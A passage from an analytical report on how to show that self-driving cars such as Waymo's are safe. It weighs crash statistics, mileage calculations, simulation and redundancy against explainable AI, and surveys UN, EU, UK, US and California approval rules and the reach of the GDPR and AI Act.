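Chance matters more for serious injuries, because the published figures imply only about 3 such crashes for Waymo, against 58 for human drivers. If the human figure is taken as exact, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers an earlier total of 127 million miles and uses a benchmark that also allows for the time of day. Waymo's cars drive more than average late at night, when people crash more often, so a benchmark that ignores the hour somewhat understates the reduction.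 The paper reports reductions of 82 per cent for any injury (interval 77 to 88), 86 per cent for airbag deployments (80 to 93) and 90 per cent for serious or fatal injuries (78 to 100).

Waymo's own staff did much of this work, but other data support it. *Safety Impact* describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts its results. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of estimating mileage, and covers all the companies that report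 driverless crashes to the US government. The mix also suggests especially large improvements at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, although this method can't show whether the overall crash rate fell.

None of these comparisons requires knowing why a car braked. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed much less than the average human driver on the same streets. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, though, and Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

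Waymo uses its Safety Framework to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, testing the software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. It then argues in a safety case that this process and its results justify driving without a human, and has the process analysed independently. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check the framework and the safety case. Waymo names no explanation method in this account, but the account is a summary, and the company's engineers may well use such methods for debugging or in unpublished parts of the safety case.

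### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far would be enough. Their report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, starts with the simplest case, in which a fleet drives n miles without a single death. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile and C is the confidence required, then

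n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F is 0.0000000109. For 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is no worse than that,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This applies to miles the earlier calculation for a fault that kills someone on one ride in a million. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

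Waymo's total is now within 2 per cent of the 275 million miles, but that distance would demonstrate safety only if it included no deaths, even ones caused by other drivers. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below that of human drivers would have only a 55 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The benchmark death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it averages over all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles.

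Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers can take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. Waymo covered roughly 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take about 60 years. The pace is rising, so it would actually take less time, but no company can drive that far before launch.

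### What a crash record leaves open

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging system. Waymo pools the miles from every software release because separating them would weaken the statistics. Pooling can hide a bad release, because one that doubled the injury rate over 5 million miles would add only three or four crashes to a total of about 180. Using death rates to show that each new version is safe would take the whole fleet about 17 months of driving per version at the 2026 pace.

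The company would notice a severe deterioration in ordinary driving much sooner, but only after people had been hurt. If a new version were as dangerous as the average human driver, a fleet covering 3.7 million miles a week would have about 14 injury crashes a week instead of two or three.

Waymo's record gives some reassurance about how its cars would perform in new cities. Its injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The cars have performed similarly in places where human injury rates differ widely. But none of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo's service already extends beyond them.

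A crash record gives better evidence about common hazards than about rare ones. If Waymo's cars shared the fault of the network that brakes for parked vans and ignores people, they would have hit many pedestrians who stepped out from behind hedges or at crossings. The total of 7 injury crashes makes this very unlikely, and engineers can conclude that without looking inside the network. But if a particular hazard, such as low sun on a wet crossing, accounts for 1 per cent of pedestrian injuries, human drivers would have had about one such crash over the same distance. A fleet that handled the hazard no better than they do would have a 39 per cent chance of having none, so engineers could learn very little from a clean record about how well the fleet handles it.

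### Other ways to fill the gaps

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and recommend adding simulation, scenario tests, mathematical modelling, hardware and software tests, and pilot studies. Scenario tests are powerful because engineers can create a rare situation as often as they like. The crash rate from one hazard is

crashes per mile = how often the situation occurs per mile × chance of a crash when it does

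Suppose that once in a million miles, a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans, barely within stopping distance. If the car avoids the pedestrian in all of 3,000 varied simulations, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it crashes in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such situations. That implies less than about one crash of this kind in a billion miles. Showing the same on the road would take about 3 billion miles of crash-free driving.

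The result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the one-in-a-million estimate. If simulated dark coats are easier to see than real ones, 3,000 successes prove little. Engineers can check the simulator against track tests, and they can also base simulations on real crashes. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

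Simulation seems clearly better than explanation for showing that new software is safe. Engineers can rerun the same scenes on every release, whereas they would have to retest any explanation after each retraining. Simulation is weaker against hazards that nobody thought to simulate. Explanations may help a little there, for example if an engineer sees a strange heat map and decides to simulate flickering street lamps.

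Near misses provide another early warning, since they are much more common than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators to a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle rules. The researchers used recordings of people driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Because the drivers were human, a company would have to check that the measure also predicts crashes for its own cars.

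Uncertainty estimates can help a car in an unfamiliar city if it slows down whenever uncertainty is high. Engineers can check the estimates by taking 1,000 detections with a stated confidence of 90 per cent and seeing whether about 900 are correct. But estimates that are accurate in Phoenix may be wrong in snow, and if the detector misses an object, it may give no warning.

Redundancy makes very low failure rates easier to demonstrate. Showing directly that a car misses a pedestrian less than once in 100 million encounters takes about 300 million test encounters. If the car has two independent detection systems, each with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the chance that both fail together is below 1 in 100 million, and each system needs only about 30,000 test encounters. As with the layers of SafeX, this holds only if the failures are independent. If just 1 per cent of one system's failures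 also disable the other, the combined rate rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in a million. Explanations could help engineers find such joint failures by showing that a camera network and a radar network both rely on the same misleading cue.

Explanations are probably most useful when a car moves to a new city. If engineers know that a weakness is caused by low contrast, for example, they can check the new streets for low contrast before sending any cars. Cautious alternatives, such as several months of driving with a person behind the wheel, cost more and may still miss a rare condition. Explanations could also help with the crashes that remain. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the totals don't show how often needless braking contributed.

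None of this supports the premise that only explanations can show a vehicle is safe. Outcomes, simulation and redundancy each provide evidence that explanations can't, and together they cover most of what a safety case requires. Waymo's record doesn't settle the question, however. A full public safety case that used no explanations would, but the company has published only an outline. A company launching an end-to-end system for the first time would have a stronger case than Waymo for using explanations as extra evidence. It would have no comparable record and would have to rely on tests of a network whose untested behaviour is hard to predict.

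### What approval law requires

Explanations could still be necessary if regulators refused to approve a vehicle without them. Atakishiyev and colleagues list compliance among their five uses for explanations.

The most important new rules come from the United Nations, which has prepared two texts on vehicles at Level 3 and above. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation is binding on those that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. This group includes Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to use it.

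A UN forum adopted both texts in June 2026, but the binding one, Regulation No. 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to it, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) was therefore too early in saying that both texts would take effect in about a month.

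Both texts centre on a safety case, which must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. Inside Global Tech reports that manufacturers also need a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after launch. UN News adds that they must equip vehicles with a system that stores safety data and show that their simulation tools are credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template did not set a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that both drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. None of these descriptions mentions a duty to explain individual driving decisions.

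The European Union already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426, which sets performance requirements and tests. Because automated driving systems are so complex, manufacturers must also supply documentation showing that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks. This documentation is close to a safety case in substance.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The government must set safety principles aimed at a standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the details of what evidence is required to later rules. It gives investigators powers to obtain information after an incident, but it doesn't require a car to produce an explanation for each decision.

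The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and Waymo's statistics rely on those reports. In January the agency published *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) to collect comments on the UN template. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and plans to accept comments until July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Stricter federal rules do not seem close, since Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the agency as pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first half of the year.

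California issues its own permits. Its established rules require a company to summarise its testing and certify that it considers the vehicles safe, and in 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring a safety case as well. The state has also long required companies testing with a human driver to report when the driver took over and what caused it. Of the rules considered here, this one comes closest to requiring an account of individual decisions, but an engineer writes the report from the logs, and the rule does not require any XAI method.

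| Rules | Safety case | Test results | Account of individual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Yes | Yes | No such duty in the published summaries |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documentation that risks are not unreasonable | Yes | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | No |
| US federal rules | No | No rule specific to automated driving | No, but companies report crashes |
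| California | Proposed in 2025 | Summary required | Only causes of takeovers in testing |

China is preparing a national regulation based on the UN template. Its representative said in January that the Chinese version would have additional and more detailed provisions, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

So manufacturers can comply with these rules without providing explanations. It is still reasonable to claim that explanations can help with compliance, because a faithful one may help a manufacturer persuade an assessor that its test results hold on other streets.

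The rules could also change. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group consider whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that people can see little of how such systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Much the same concerns motivate XAI. But Japan has so far proposed only a process, starting with a list of issues, and regulators might choose better logs and replays instead of explanations. The Netherlands presented a different approach the same month, in which regulators would check how a company manages its data, training, testing and updates, without setting technical requirements for the AI itself.

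### How far the GDPR and the AI Act reach

Two general EU laws contain rights to explanation, but neither fits driving well. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, using personal data, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. These rules could well apply if a robotaxi company's software automatically banned a customer.

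The rules fit braking less naturally, because they were written with decisions such as refusing credit in mind, and it is doubtful that a court would treat each steering or braking command as a decision about a person. A lawyer could still argue that they cover a car's failure to stop, since a video of a pedestrian can be personal data and a collision certainly has a significant effect. In a 2025 case on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If that reasoning extended to driving, the explanation would have to be faithful, so a plausible sentence from a text generator would not be enough. The explanation would also come after the event and go to the person affected, so it would not help a regulator decide whether to approve the car.

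The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, but most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to motor vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle-approval rules on AI safety components. The Act's separate right to an explanation of individual decisions covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit, not a car's driving. Carmakers in the EU could therefore still face a duty to make driving AI interpretable, but only through the vehicle-approval rules.
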